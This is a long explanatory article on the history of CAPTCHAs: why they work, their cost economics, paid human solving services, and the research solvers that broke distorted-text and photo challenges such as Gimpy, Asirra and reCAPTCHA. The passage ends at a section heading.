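# How image recognition defeated CAPTCHA, and the bot defences tried since

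## What a CAPTCHA is and when it works

A CAPTCHA is an automatic test that a website uses to tell human visitors from programs. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In Alan Turing's test, a human judge questions a hidden partner and tries to work out whether it is a person or a machine; in a CAPTCHA, the judge is a computer. The most common kinds have been text challenges, where the visitor types distorted letters or digits, and image challenges, where the visitor picks out or clicks things in pictures. Both depend on a task that nearly everyone can do and software cannot.

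That premise no longer holds for either kind. Programs that learn from examples removed it first for distorted text and then for photographs, and websites have since tried quite different ways of keeping out bots, meaning programs that visit websites automatically. (Plenty of bots are harmless. Search engines run them to index the web.)

### What websites defend against

Baird and Luk (2003) point out in *Protecting Websites with Reading-Based CAPTCHAs* that much of the abuse consists of acts nobody would mind if one person did them once. Opening a free email account becomes abuse when someone opens thousands to send spam, and voting in an online poll becomes abuse when someone votes repeatedly. In November 1999 the news site Slashdot asked its readers to name the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their school, and students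 at MIT did the same. MIT finished with 21,156 votes to Carnegie Mellon's 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003) tell this story in *CAPTCHA*, the paper that formally defined the test, as a reason for wanting one.

Other abuses follow the same pattern. Bots fill blog comments and forums with advertising links, try lists of likely passwords on login pages, and buy up tickets before people can. They also scrape sites, which means copying their content in bulk, and the bot's operator can use the copy to set up a competing service.

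### One challenge, from the page to the server

Andrei Broder and colleagues at Digital Equipment Corporation built the first CAPTCHA in 1997 for AltaVista, the company's search engine. AltaVista let anyone submit a web address for indexing, and people were using programs to submit huge numbers of addresses to push their own pages up the results. The patent, *Method for selectively restricting access to computer systems* (Lillibridge, Abadi and colleagues, 2001), describes the whole exchange and still shows clearly what a CAPTCHA does.

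A visitor asks to add an address. The server generates a random string S, eight characters long in the patent's example, bends and stretches the letters, lays them over a confusing background such as a maze, and sends the picture to the visitor's browser. It also sends the time T, the visitor's request Q, and a hash H(S, T, Q, M), where M is a secret that only the server holds. A hash is a scrambled value that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so sending it to the browser doesn't reveal the string. The visitor types an answer A, and the browser returns it with the other items unchanged. The server then computes H(A, T, Q, M). If this matches the returned hash and no more than about five minutes have passed, the server carries out the request.

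The design saves memory because the server need not keep a list of open challenges. However, a program could send one solved answer repeatedly until the five minutes ran out. To prevent this, the server in the patent keeps a short list of recently used values and refuses repeats. Another variant caps the number of wrong guesses at each picture, although blind guessing is unlikely to succeed when eight letters and digits allow more than two trillion strings.

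Many sites now use an outside provider, such as Google's reCAPTCHA, to show the challenge, check the answer and confirm the result to the site. As with a CAPTCHA that a site runs itself, the server receives a correct answer but no evidence of who or what produced it.

### The argument of 2003

Von Ahn and colleagues credit the idea to an unpublished manuscript by the cryptographer Moni Naor and to the AltaVista system, and say they coined the term CAPTCHA in 2000. In 2003 they added a reason to trust such a test.

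"CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security" notes that nobody can prove that no program will ever pass a test that people pass, because the human brain is in a sense a program that does. The paper therefore borrows an approach from cryptography, where a cipher rests on a problem that experts have tried hard to solve and could not, such as factoring very large numbers. A CAPTCHA would rest on an unsolved problem in artificial intelligence. The paper defines a test as an (α, β, η)-CAPTCHA if at least a share α of people pass it with probability greater than β, and if anyone could turn a program that passes with probability greater than η into a solution of an AI problem that the field agrees is hard. The test's code must be public, with only its random choices hidden, so an attacker can't rely on a stolen answer list and has to make progress on the AI problem.

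They called this a win-win: either the test holds and websites can tell people from programs, or somebody breaks it and solves a useful AI problem. Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had already broken Yahoo's distorted-word test with a program that passed it about 80% of the time, and the paper welcomes this as progress.

This argument works better for a researcher than for whoever runs Yahoo's sign-up page, since the second "win" leaves that page undefended. The paper also acknowledges that the guarantee covers only tests with a proof attached. Yahoo's test had none, so a program might pass by exploiting some quirk of the test without getting better at reading distorted text in general. And "hard" means only that researchers currently agree a problem is hard. The paper concedes that many of them expected every such problem to be solved eventually.

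The reply to that worry was that a CAPTCHA has to hold only for the few minutes a challenge is open, whereas a cipher may have to protect a message for years. Once programs can solve one problem, a site can switch to another without making earlier sign-ups less safe. This works as long as there is another unsolved problem that people find easy.

### What an attempt costs and what it earns

Whether a CAPTCHA does its job in practice depends on money at least as much as on AI. Let c be the cost of one attempt, v the value of one success, and p the pass rate, the share of whole challenges that a solver (a program that answers CAPTCHAs) gets accepted. One success takes 1/p attempts on average, so it costs c/p, and abuse pays while

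c/p < v.

Suppose an attempt costs $0.0005 and a new account is worth one cent. A solver that passes 5% of the time needs 20 attempts per account on average, which cost one cent, so the abuser breaks even. At 10%, each account costs half a cent and the abuser keeps the other half. A site can lower the pass rate with a better puzzle, lower the value of an account by closing abusive ones sooner, or raise the cost of an attempt, for instance by making the visitor's device finish a calculation before the site answers (proof of work).

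Retries help the attacker. If tries are independent, the chance of at least one pass in k of them is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.4 and three tries this is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. Sites can hardly forbid retries, because people fail as well.

A designer can make a CAPTCHA harder for programs by requiring several passes. In an example from von Ahn and colleagues, a program that passes 10% of the time passes twice in a row only 1% of the time. They show that enough rounds can widen any gap between people and programs, however small, as much as the designer likes. Suppose people pass a single challenge 90% of the time and a program passes 40% of the time. If the site sets six challenges and requires at least five correct answers, the program gets in only about 4% of the time. People still get in about 89% of the time, but they have to work through six puzzles instead of one.

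The inequality also explains why researchers have called a CAPTCHA broken even when software rarely passes it, since each software attempt costs almost nothing. If c is a thousandth of a cent and an account is still worth a cent, the break-even pass rate falls to 0.1%, and a solver that passes 1% of the time brings in ten times what it costs to run. In *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, a Microsoft study that used an older name for CAPTCHAs, Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) warned that a test might not be good enough if people passed it 90% of the time and programs 1% of the time. They wanted programs to pass no more than 0.01% of the time while people still passed about 90% of the time.

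The second figure comes from the cost of hiring people to solve CAPTCHAs. The reasoning seems to be that an attacker will use whichever is cheaper, software at c/p or a person at the going wage, so a site gains nothing by making software more expensive than hiring people.

Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011), in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, thought a limit of one success in 10,000 attempts too ambitious, because random guesses can succeed that often. One early Yahoo test, for example, drew its answers from a dictionary of about 561 words, so a blind guess was right about once in 561 tries, nearly eighteen times the limit. The paper counted a CAPTCHA as broken if a solver passed at least 1% of the time. To reduce the effect of luck, it also called for testing on at least 1,000 challenges that the solver had not seen before, so that reaching 1% would take at least ten correct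 answers.

A site is not necessarily overrun as soon as a solver reaches either threshold. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues reported in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010) that many forums blocked a network address after five to seven failed attempts. With six tries before the block, a solver with a 1% pass rate gets through about 6% of the time, and one with a 30% pass rate gets through about 88% of the time. The weaker solver needs many fresh addresses, which cost money and so raise c again. A CAPTCHA that is "broken" at 1% cannot protect a site by itself.

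### Hiring people to solve them

Motoyama and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, studied the other way to get past a CAPTCHA, which is to pay people to solve it instead of using AI. This was an established trade by 2010. When a customer's program reached a challenge, it sent the picture to a retail service, a worker typed what it showed, and the answer came back before the challenge expired.

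The researchers paid eight services in this market to solve CAPTCHAs. They collected about 7,500 challenges of each type from 25 popular websites and from reCAPTCHA, and for about five months in 2009 and 2010 they sent one challenge every five minutes to all eight services at once. They never used the answers on the sites concerned, and two of the services closed during the study. They treated the most frequent answer as correct. A hand check of about 1,000 pictures suggested this was wrong about 8% of the time, so the accuracy figures are a little rough. All but one of the services answered correctly 86–89% of the time. The median answer took 14 seconds.

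Retail prices ran from $1 to $20 per 1,000 challenges. Wages had fallen. Offers of up to $10 per 1,000 were routine in 2007, but by 2010 $0.75 was common and some workers earned $0.50, which is the $0.0005 per attempt in the example above. On one job site that published its workers' earnings, the top 100 had average monthly earnings of $106 at the start of December 2009, which later fell to $47 after the site cut its bonuses.

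To find out where the workers lived, the researchers sent in their own challenges. Some spelled out numbers in 21 languages, with Klingon as a control, and others asked for the current time in various languages. Of the 1,583 replies that gave a recognisable time, 78% matched China's time zone. The largest service handled 27 to 41 challenges a second without reaching its limit, which implies that at least 400 to 500 people were working at the time.

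Human solvers were also cheaper than software. In the paper's example, a program that solves a new type of CAPTCHA costs $10,000 to write and is right 30% of the time. It would have to run more than 65 million times before it became cheaper than labour at $0.50 per 1,000 CAPTCHAs, and a site that noticed could change its puzzle long before then. The owner of one solving service, interviewed for the paper, had tried software and called it "a big waste of time".

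In 2010, Motoyama and colleagues concluded that CAPTCHAs had succeeded at telling people from machines, since no general solver existed, but had failed to stop automated access, since anyone could buy a million answers for $1,000. CAPTCHAs still added a cost to each new account. The researchers estimated that a spam message sent from a webmail account earned about $0.00001, so at $1 per 1,000 answers, a spammer had to send about 100 messages from a new account to recover that cost. They cautioned that this estimate rests on a single earlier study of a different kind of spam. Whatever the exact figure, the spammer loses money if the site closes the account before it reaches that point and profits if the site closes it later.

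Even before neural networks played much part in solving them, CAPTCHAs only made abusing a site more expensive. That expense was enough to protect a small blog that nobody would pay to spam. For people who created accounts in bulk on Facebook or YouTube, it was "little more than a speed bump", according to Krebs on Security (2010), a news site on computer crime. People were still being paid to solve CAPTCHAs around 2021, when the head of an intelligence team at the security company F5 took a job at a solving farm and described it in *I Was a Human CAPTCHA Solver*.

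### Neural networks, and the difference between naming and locating

Motoyama and colleagues acknowledged that a technological breakthrough could reverse people's advantage over software. Neural networks were that breakthrough, and the solver studies are hard to follow without knowing a few basic ideas about these networks.

A neural network is a program whose output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Researchers train it on many examples labelled with the right answer, called training data, such as pictures of letters, each with the name of its letter. The network gives an answer for each example, and the training procedure measures the error and shifts every number slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After many rounds, the network can often identify letters in pictures that were not in the training data, without anyone having to write rules for what each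 letter looks like. Researchers test the network on labelled examples they kept out of the training, because it can do well on its training pictures by memorising them.

When a site changes its puzzle, someone building a solver can use new examples in place of weeks of expert programming. In 2005 this was only partly possible. Chellapilla and colleagues labelled 2,500 challenges of each type by hand and used the same network design for all of them to recognise single characters, but they still had to write separate code for each type to find the characters.

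The same distinction between naming and locating applies to pictures. Naming a picture means giving the whole picture one label, such as "bus". Locating means working out which part of the picture the bus occupies, and there may be three buses, or one half hidden behind a tree. The strictest version of locating assigns every pixel to a class, such as vehicle, pedestrian or road marking. According to Scale AI, which supplies labelled data, a person has to mark each pixel by hand to produce training data for this, so examples are slow to collect. Locating is also an older idea in bot defence than distorted text. Lillibridge and colleagues report that Digital Equipment Corporation ran an online poll in 1996 that put an American flag at a random place on the screen and made visitors click on it before they could give an opinion.

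Image challenges have used both naming and locating tasks. A grid of nine separate photographs requires the solver to name what is in each one, while a large photograph cut into squares requires it to locate an object. In either case, a solver's per-image accuracy, the share of single pictures it labels correctly, differs from its pass rate. If a network names each photograph correctly 90% of the time, its errors are independent, and the site requires all nine answers to be correct, its pass rate is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. With three tries, it has a 77% chance of passing at least once.

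## Distorted text and the first neural solvers

To solve a text challenge, a program has to locate each character in the right order, which researchers call segmentation, and then identify it, which they call recognition. Many early tests relied almost entirely on recognition being hard. They bent and tilted the letters because the text-reading software of the time was made for clean scans of documents and failed on warped print.

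Suppose a program separates the characters correctly in a share s of challenges, and then recognises each character with probability r. If its errors are independent, its pass rate on an n-character challenge is

p = s × rⁿ.

Microsoft's researchers set a target pass rate for programs of at most 0.01%. If a challenge has eight characters and a program always finds them (s = 1), the distortion has to be bad enough that the program reads fewer than a third of them, since 0.316⁸ is about 0.0001. People would still have to read nearly all of them. If a program can read 95% of characters, recognition alone only lowers its pass rate to 66%. The target is then met only if the program segments the characters correctly in at most about one in 6,600 challenges.

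### Gimpy

Yahoo's sign-up test, EZ-Gimpy, showed one distorted word, drawn from a short dictionary, on a cluttered background. A harder test, Gimpy, showed ten words in overlapping pairs, and the visitor had to name any three.

*Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (Mori and Malik, 2003) tested two programs on EZ-Gimpy. One looked for likely letters, then checked which dictionary words they could spell, and got 158 of 191 pictures right (83%). The other compared the picture with whole words and got 176 right (92%). On Gimpy, single letters were no use, because the overlapping words hid so much that even a person could hardly name a letter seen on its own. The whole-word program still found three correct words 33% of the time. That figure comes from only 24 pictures, so the true rate could be quite different, but it would be well above 1%.

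Neither program was a neural network, and both relied heavily on a dictionary of possible words. EZ-Gimpy's dictionary was so short that a few legible letters were often enough to identify the word. In *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs*, Moy and colleagues (2004) raised the success rate on EZ-Gimpy to 99% and read all four letters of a third test, Gimpy-r, 78% of the time.

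Manuel Blum, who had co-written the "win-win" argument, told SIAM News in *Up to the Challenge* that he was impressed and grateful. Udi Manber of Yahoo said that, as an academic, he thought it was nice, but "with my Yahoo hat on, there's more work to be done."

### Single letters

*Using Character Recognition and Segmentation to Tell Computer from Humans* describes a Microsoft test that used random strings, so a dictionary could not help a program guess the letters. It was still unclear whether distortion could stop a program that already knew where each letter was.

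Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues (2005) tested this in *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition*, comparing 44 employees of a large software company with a neural network. Both had to name single characters, each in its own box, so neither had to segment the image. The researchers ran seven experiments, each with a different kind of warping or clutter, and raised the difficulty well past what any real site would use.

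The network did at least as well as the people in all seven tests. With fine ripples along the strokes of the letters, people did very well at the first two of four levels and poorly at the last two. The network read more than 99.5% of characters at the first three levels and more than 96% at the fourth. When thin arcs crossed the letters, people's accuracy fell quickly once the arcs became dense, while the network's never dropped below 95%. Only thick arcs across the letters greatly reduced the network's accuracy, and they reduced people's accuracy more, because they covered up the letters themselves.

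The comparison is a little unfair to the employees, because the network had trained on 90,000 examples of the same distortions, all in one typeface, and they had no such practice. This hardly matters for a website, since an attacker can also train a network and visitors won't practise. Chellapilla and colleagues concluded that a text challenge was now about as hard to break as its characters were to segment, and that designers should base their challenges on segmentation.

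### Arcs, lines and crowded letters

Microsoft already ran a test of this kind, which Hotmail had first used in 2002 and the designers kept improving. By 2007 it showed eight characters, a mix of capital letters and digits, among arcs of various thicknesses. The arcs were meant to look like characters and make the real ones harder for a program to pick out.

Yan and El Ahmad (2008), in *A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA*, studied 100 of these challenges, wrote a program to separate the characters, and tested it on 500 new challenges. The program used no neural network, yet it separated all eight characters correctly in 92% of the new challenges, taking under a tenth of a second for each. It succeeded partly because the designers had kept the thick arcs from crossing the letters so that people could read the text. This made the arcs fairly easy to distinguish from letters by shape and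 position. The fixed length also helped, since the program always knew how many characters to look for.

The paper is best known for an overall success rate of about 61%, which Yan and El Ahmad estimated without running a recogniser on the separated characters. They took a 95% recognition rate per character from Microsoft's research and calculated 0.92 × 0.95⁸. They thought this was cautious, because the real letters were less distorted than those in Microsoft's experiments. Even if the estimate were fifty times too high, Microsoft would have missed its 0.01% target by a wide margin. The researchers told the company in September 2007 and, at its request, kept the attack confidential until the following April.

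Yan and El Ahmad also attacked two other styles of defence. Yahoo joined its letters with angled lines, and a variant of the program separated the letters in 77% of those challenges. Google crowded its letters together, which cut the program's success at separating them to 12% and its estimated pass rate to 8.7%. Google seems to have fixed that weakness before the paper appeared. Yahoo switched to crowding in March 2008, but its version was poorly made, and Yan and El Ahmad estimated that a program could pass it 26% of the time.

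Crowding the letters together looked like the best of the three defences, but it made some challenges ambiguous to people. When letters are crowded, "rn" looks like "m" and "cl" looks like "d". About 6% of Google's challenges and 10% of Yahoo's new ones contained ambiguities like these, and in some cases a person couldn't be sure of the answer.

Three years later Bursztein and colleagues tested a single program on the text challenges of 15 popular sites and services. The program could skip challenges when its confidence was low, so the table gives the share of attempted challenges that it answered correctly.

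| Main defence against segmentation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Confusing background | Captcha.net 73%, NIH 72%, Blizzard 70%, Authorize 66%, Reddit 42%, Skyrock 2% |
| Lines through the text | Slashdot 35%, Digg 20%, CNN 16% |
| Crowded letters | Megaupload 93%, eBay 43%, Baidu 5%, Google 0%, reCAPTCHA 0% |
| None listed | Wikipedia 25% |

The program broke 13 of the 15 CAPTCHAs by the paper's 1% threshold, seven of them without the researchers having to write a new algorithm. Simple learning methods were good enough for recognition, which never limited the program.

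eBay's fixed format undermined an otherwise sound defence. The program could not detect where one digit ended and the next began, but eBay always used six digits of roughly equal width, so the program could estimate where to cut and passed 43% of the time. Google's scheme, which had then been in use for more than four years, resisted the attack. It varied both the number of characters and their widths, and Bursztein and colleagues recommended that other schemes do the same. reCAPTCHA also resisted the attack, but people found it hard to solve. In earlier measurements that the paper cites, hired solvers got at most 72–75% of its challenges right, against 89–98% for four other schemes.

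So in 2011 a carefully made text challenge could still stop a good research program. The paper did suggest a way to handle crowded letters, which was to recognise them without separating them first.

### Reading the whole string at once

The program that did this most convincingly came from Google, where the Street View team wanted to read house numbers in photographs and put them on maps. House numbers come in many typefaces and may be at odd angles, in shadow or half hidden. Earlier systems had read them the way CAPTCHA solvers read text, by finding the number, cutting it into digits and identifying each one.

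Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, dropped the cutting. Their neural network takes in the whole picture and estimates how many characters there are and which character is in each position. It then gives the string that is most probable overall:

P(string) = P(length) × P(1st character) × P(2nd character) × …

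The paper works through an invented example, a house number 175 beside the edge of a door. The edge looks a bit like a fourth digit, perhaps a 1. The network assigns a probability of 0.9 to a length of three, 0.09 to a length of four, and 0.9 to each of the first three digits. The probability of "175" is therefore 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The probability of "1751" is about 1%, because a length of four is unlikely and the last digit is uncertain. The network never has to locate the boundaries between digits.

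The segmentation defence stopped working because crowding, arcs and varying lengths were meant to make a program cut in the wrong place, and a network that learns from whole strings makes no cuts. Touching letters are simply part of the examples it learns from. Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that such a network learns to separate the letters internally, in its earlier stages of processing. In their experiments, networks with more stages did better, and enlarging a network with few stages did not make up the difference.

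On a public collection of house numbers, the network got every digit right in 96% of the numbers. The researchers put human accuracy at 98%, which the network matched when it skipped the roughly 4% of pictures where its confidence was lowest. Google used the system to read close to 100 million house numbers.

The team then trained a similar network on the hardest category of text from reCAPTCHA, one of the two schemes that had resisted attack in 2011. The network was 99.8% accurate on 100,000 test pictures. Each picture contained one of the two words in a challenge, so the program would have passed about 99.6% of challenges even on a site that checked both words.

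An outsider could not easily have repeated this in 2013, because Google owned reCAPTCHA and trained the network on millions of its pictures. Google also had an interest in how people interpreted the result. Its researchers insisted in the paper that reCAPTCHA as a whole was no weaker, since it already weighed other signs of whether a visitor was human, but they conceded that the usefulness of distorted text as a test by itself was "significantly diminished".

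In 2014 Google stopped relying on distorted text in reCAPTCHA. The new version asked many visitors only to tick a checkbox and gave others photo puzzles. *I Am Robot* (Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis, 2016) describes the timing as fitting, because other researchers had recently presented an attack that worked on text challenges in general. Google's 2013 paper suggests the change was already under way, since it describes distorted text as increasingly a way to observe how visitors interact with the test.

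### Fewer examples

Two later studies showed that it was risky for sites other than Google to rely on nobody collecting millions of labelled pictures of their particular puzzle.

The first came from Vicarious, a Californian AI company that had announced a CAPTCHA solver in 2013 without publishing the research. According to Live Science's *Robot Cracks Those Curvy Captchas in Minutes* (2017), critics wanted a peer-reviewed paper before they would accept the claim. George and colleagues (2017) published one in the journal Science, *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*. Their model used ideas from neuroscience about how people recognise a shape after seeing only a few examples, and separated characters without rules written for any particular CAPTCHA.

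The paper reports that the model needed 300 times less data than deep neural networks, but on a benchmark of text in photographs rather than CAPTCHAs. Science Friday's *Could this AI mean the death of CAPTCHA* says it needed around 5,000 times fewer training images. The model was far less accurate than Google's network. It solved 66.6% of reCAPTCHA challenges, compared with 87.4% for people, and about 57% of Yahoo's and PayPal's, all far more than an attacker needs.

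*Yet Another Text Captcha Solver* (Ye, Tang and colleagues, 2018), which cites those figures, still used a neural network but reduced the labelling work in another way. Most of the training pictures were imitations generated by a program, so their answers were already known. For each scheme, the solver needed only 500 labelled real challenges, which one person could label in under two hours. An earlier neural solver would have needed 2.3 million.

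The researchers tested the solver on 11 schemes then in use at 32 of the world's 50 most popular websites, with 1,000 new challenges for each. Pass rates included 92% for the Chinese portal Sohu, 87% for eBay, 78% for Wikipedia, 70% for Microsoft and 34% for Baidu. The solver passed only 3% of challenges from Google's own text scheme, which was still used on some pages, because the imitations did not look enough like the real ones. The rates are probably somewhat inflated, since the researchers kept only challenges on which three human labellers agreed, which would have removed the most ambiguous ones.

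Ye and colleagues also measured how much crowding the letters still helped to block their solver. The solver passed 65% of the time when neighbouring letters overlapped by 4 pixels, and 25% when they overlapped by 10. Earlier research had found that people struggle once the overlap exceeds 6 pixels. Rotating the letters barely affected the solver, which failed on 9 of 2,000 challenges at 60 degrees.

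This undercut the old advice to change the puzzle whenever someone broke it. In 2010 a new puzzle could make a solver that had cost thousands of dollars worthless, but by 2018 an attacker could build a replacement with an afternoon of labelling and a few days of computing. Guixin Ye, the study's lead author, said in Lancaster University's *New attack could make website security captchas obsolete* that "websites should be abandoning captchas". Two years later the same group published *Using Generative Adversarial Networks to Break and Protect Text Captchas*, which included a countermeasure that greatly reduced their own solver's success. That result is weak evidence of how well the countermeasure would work against a solver trained to cope with it.

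Many sites were slow to follow Google. In April 2018, most of the 50 most popular websites still used text challenges somewhere on their sites. Simple visual puzzles also survive on some sites that cannot run scripts in the visitor's browser and so have little other information for telling people from bots. But Help Net Security's *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* reports that two researchers in Bern solved one such puzzle with circle-detection mathematics from the 1970s.

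## Photograph puzzles and the solver studies

Designers turned to photographs because making distorted text harder for programs also made it harder for people. People can easily tell a cat from a dog in a snapshot, but most software of the 2000s could not. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a user study of reCAPTCHA, traces image challenges to a 2004 proposal by Chew and Tygar. According to Sivakorn and colleagues, one version showed six pictures of the same thing, such as an astronaut, and asked the visitor to type what it was. Another asked which of six pictures did not belong.

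Photograph puzzles take more preparation than text puzzles because someone has to look at each picture and record what it shows, whereas a server generates distorted text from a known answer. Every image challenge therefore needs a large stock of labelled pictures, and so does anyone who wants to train a solver for it.

### Cats and dogs

Asirra, a Microsoft test from 2007, showed 12 photographs of cats and dogs and asked the visitor to pick out all the cats. *Asirra* (Elson, Douceur and colleagues, 2007) reported that people passed 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds. The photographs came from Petfinder.com, a site that finds homes for animals, where volunteers had already labelled them. In return, Asirra put an "adopt me" link under each photograph.

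The designers relied on the size of the collection. John Douceur told The Spokesman-Review that with only 15 or so pictures, someone could spend a weekend putting them all in a database. Petfinder had 2.2 million pictures in March 2007 and added 10,000 a day. Yu and Yan point out in *Security Design in Human Computation Games* that Microsoft also kept the labels secret. This departed from the 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA, which allows only the test's random choices to be secret.

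A huge collection stops a program from looking up the answers. It is no help against a program that can recognise a cat it has never seen before. If such a program labels each photograph correctly with probability a, its pass rate on 12 photographs follows as it did for a grid of nine:

p = a¹².

Random guessing gets all 12 photos right once in 4,096 tries, or 0.02% of the time, which is twice the limit of 0.01% that other Microsoft researchers had proposed two years earlier. Elson and colleagues nevertheless expected computers to have no better than a 1 in 54,000 chance, barring a major advance in machine vision. They presumably meant Asirra with added safeguards, since their paper also describes two algorithms for widening the gap between people and programs.

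Golle's *Machine Learning Attacks Against the ASIRRA CAPTCHA* (2008) describes a program that told cats from dogs with 82.7% accuracy. Its chance of classifying all 12 photographs in a challenge correctly was about 10% (0.827¹²), ten times the level at which Bursztein and colleagues would later call a CAPTCHA broken. Asirra's designers had estimated that image-recognition software would pass 0.2% of the time, which corresponds to about 60% accuracy on each photograph. Raising that accuracy to 82.7% makes a pass nearly fifty times as likely.

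Golle thought sites could still use Asirra if they limited attempts, and one of the designers' two algorithms, called a token bucket, helped with that. He advised against the other, which gave visitors partial credit for a nearly correct answer. A program that classifies 82.7% of photographs correctly gets exactly 11 of the 12 right about 26% of the time, so forgiving one mistake helps it far more than it helps people, who rarely make any.

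In late 2013 Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, ran a public contest to classify Asirra's photographs. Entrants received 25,000 labelled photographs to train on and had to label another 12,500, according to *Image classification with Convolutional Neural Networks*, an online lesson built around the contest. BigDATAwire (2013) reported that the prize was a $76 donation to an animal charity, and that the organisers still warned that the photographs were so varied that classifying them accurately by computer would be difficult. Pierre Sermanet won with a neural network that was right 98.9% of the time, according to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Wins Dogs vs Cats competition on Kaggle* (2014).

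| Who or what labels the photographs | Per-image accuracy | Pass rate on 12 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50% | 0.02% |
| Software, on the designers' estimate | about 60% | 0.2% |
| Golle's program, 2008 | 82.7% | 10% |
| Sermanet's network, 2014 | 98.9% | 88% |

Adding more photographs could not have saved Asirra, because it would have had to show more than 400 to limit a program with Sermanet's accuracy to a 1% pass rate.

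### Why the cost fell

Golle's program classified photographs by colour and texture, features a person had picked in advance. Because Microsoft kept its labels secret, he also needed 13,000 photographs labelled by hand, work that Yu and Yan call tedious and expensive. Yu and Yan were then designing an online game in which players would label cats and dogs for fun, which suggests how scarce labelled pictures were.

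By 2014 researchers had large public collections of labelled photographs, the best known being ImageNet, and neural networks that learned which features mattered. Sermanet had just won an ImageNet contest for locating objects. Researchers also began to give away networks already trained on these collections. Such a network can already detect features such as fur, wheels and outlines, so adapting it to a new task takes far fewer examples and far less computing than training a new one.

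In Microsoft's *22 Minutes to 2nd Place in a Kaggle Competition*, a rented computer took just under 23 minutes to run the 25,000 contest photographs through a network, and another 36 seconds to use the results to learn to tell cats from dogs. It then labelled 98.89% of photographs correctly, nearly the winning score. Microsoft acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because it tested on photographs it had set aside itself rather than on the contest's own test set. But almost none of the labour that protected Asirra in 2008 was still needed, and anyone can now download a labelled set of Asirra photographs from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data.

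### Google's first grids

Google's image challenges, which replaced most of reCAPTCHA's distorted text after 2014, began with a sample picture and nine candidates, mostly of food or animals. The visitor picked the candidates that showed the same kind of thing as the sample. Later versions dropped the sample and took three main forms:

- Nine separate photographs, from which the visitor picks every one that shows, say, stairs.
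- One photograph cut into 16 squares, where the visitor marks every square that contains part of, say, a motorcycle.
- Nine separate photographs again, except that a new one replaces each photograph the visitor clicks, until none of them shows the object.

Only the puzzle that divides one photograph into 16 squares tests whether the visitor can locate an object. The visitor has to mark every square that contains part of the object, even one that shows only the end of a handlebar.

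Sivakorn and colleagues tested the food-and-animals version. Their program got a list of descriptive words for each picture from an existing image-recognition service, then chose the pictures whose words best matched the object in the question. It also used Google's own reverse image search. It passed 70.78% of 2,235 live challenges, taking about 19 seconds on each.

Part of that success came from how Google ran the test. Ten kinds of object accounted for over 91% of the answers. Google also reused pictures, and one served as the sample in 92 of the 700 challenges the researchers saved. reCAPTCHA also allowed one wrong choice if the visitor had found all the right pictures. On the saved challenges, the best recognition service picked exactly the right set 40% of the time, but with this allowance it would have passed 61%. Pass rates depend on the marking as well as the pictures, and Asirra's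 a¹² formula holds only when a site marks strictly.

The same program solved 83.5% of 200 challenges from Facebook, which gave people who sent suspicious links a similar test. Facebook's pictures were larger, and its wrong answers were unrelated to the right ones. Google made the choice harder, for instance by surrounding a picture of soup with pictures of other dishes.

The researchers also sent the 700 saved challenges to a commercial service that employed people to solve them, at $2 per 1,000. Fewer than half of the answers would have passed, partly because 88 requests timed out, though the workers might have improved with practice. A version of the program that used no online services solved about 42% on ordinary hardware, at almost no cost. In 2010 Motoyama and colleagues had found that people were cheaper than software, but that no longer looked true for this kind of puzzle.

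After the researchers reported their findings to Google, it removed the sample picture and the leniency and changed how it assessed visitors. Facebook did not tell them of any changes.

### Harder pictures

Google then made the pictures harder, replacing plates of food with cluttered street scenes. Hossen, Tu and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2*. They tried four commercial image-recognition services on 100 live challenges each, with pass rates between 19% and 47%. A network the researchers trained on more than 98,000 pictures passed 21%. When a square contained a crosswalk, a car and a traffic light, the services might list everything except the crosswalk. They also missed objects when a square held only a sliver of them.

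So the change worked, for a while and against programs that only named things. Even 19% was far more than an attacker needed.

The researchers' own solver used a network that draws a box around each object it finds, and worked out which squares the box touched. It passed 656 of 788 live challenges on four websites, or 83.25%, in about 20 seconds each. On the grids that replace a photograph after each click, it passed 71% and took 44 seconds. The 71% figure is based on only 87 challenges, so the true rate could plausibly be about 60% to 80%.

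Public image collections supplied much of the training data, since they already included several of reCAPTCHA's most common objects, such as buses, bicycles and traffic lights. The researchers hand-labelled the rest, 4,800 pictures from the web and 2,100 from reCAPTCHA. Training took about two and a half weeks on a single consumer graphics card. The task was easier because reCAPTCHA used only 19 kinds of object, and five of them made up over 78% of the static grids.

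Google had also begun to blur some pictures or cover them with noise. Hossen and colleagues suspected that it was using adversarial examples, which are pictures altered to make a neural network misread them. They could not confirm this, but the noise did hinder their solver. In 52 very noisy pictures, it at first found 114 of 203 objects. After they trained it on noisy pictures, including 500 from reCAPTCHA, it found 167. Distorted text had failed in the same way, as each new distortion worked only until somebody trained a network on it.

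Websites that use reCAPTCHA can choose how strict it is. The setting made no visible difference in this study, where the solver passed 82% of the time on the easiest setting and 84% on the strictest. However, with 50 challenges per setting, only a large effect would have shown up.

When the researchers controlled the browser with a different, widely used automation program, the pass rate fell to 32%. reCAPTCHA rejected many answers that appeared correct and refused 12 of the 100 requests outright. The solver was no worse at recognising objects than before, so reCAPTCHA must have been assessing the visitor as well as the answer.

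Hossen and colleagues reported an early version of their solver to Google in August 2019. By March 2020 they had noticed no change that would stop it.

### A rival's version of the test

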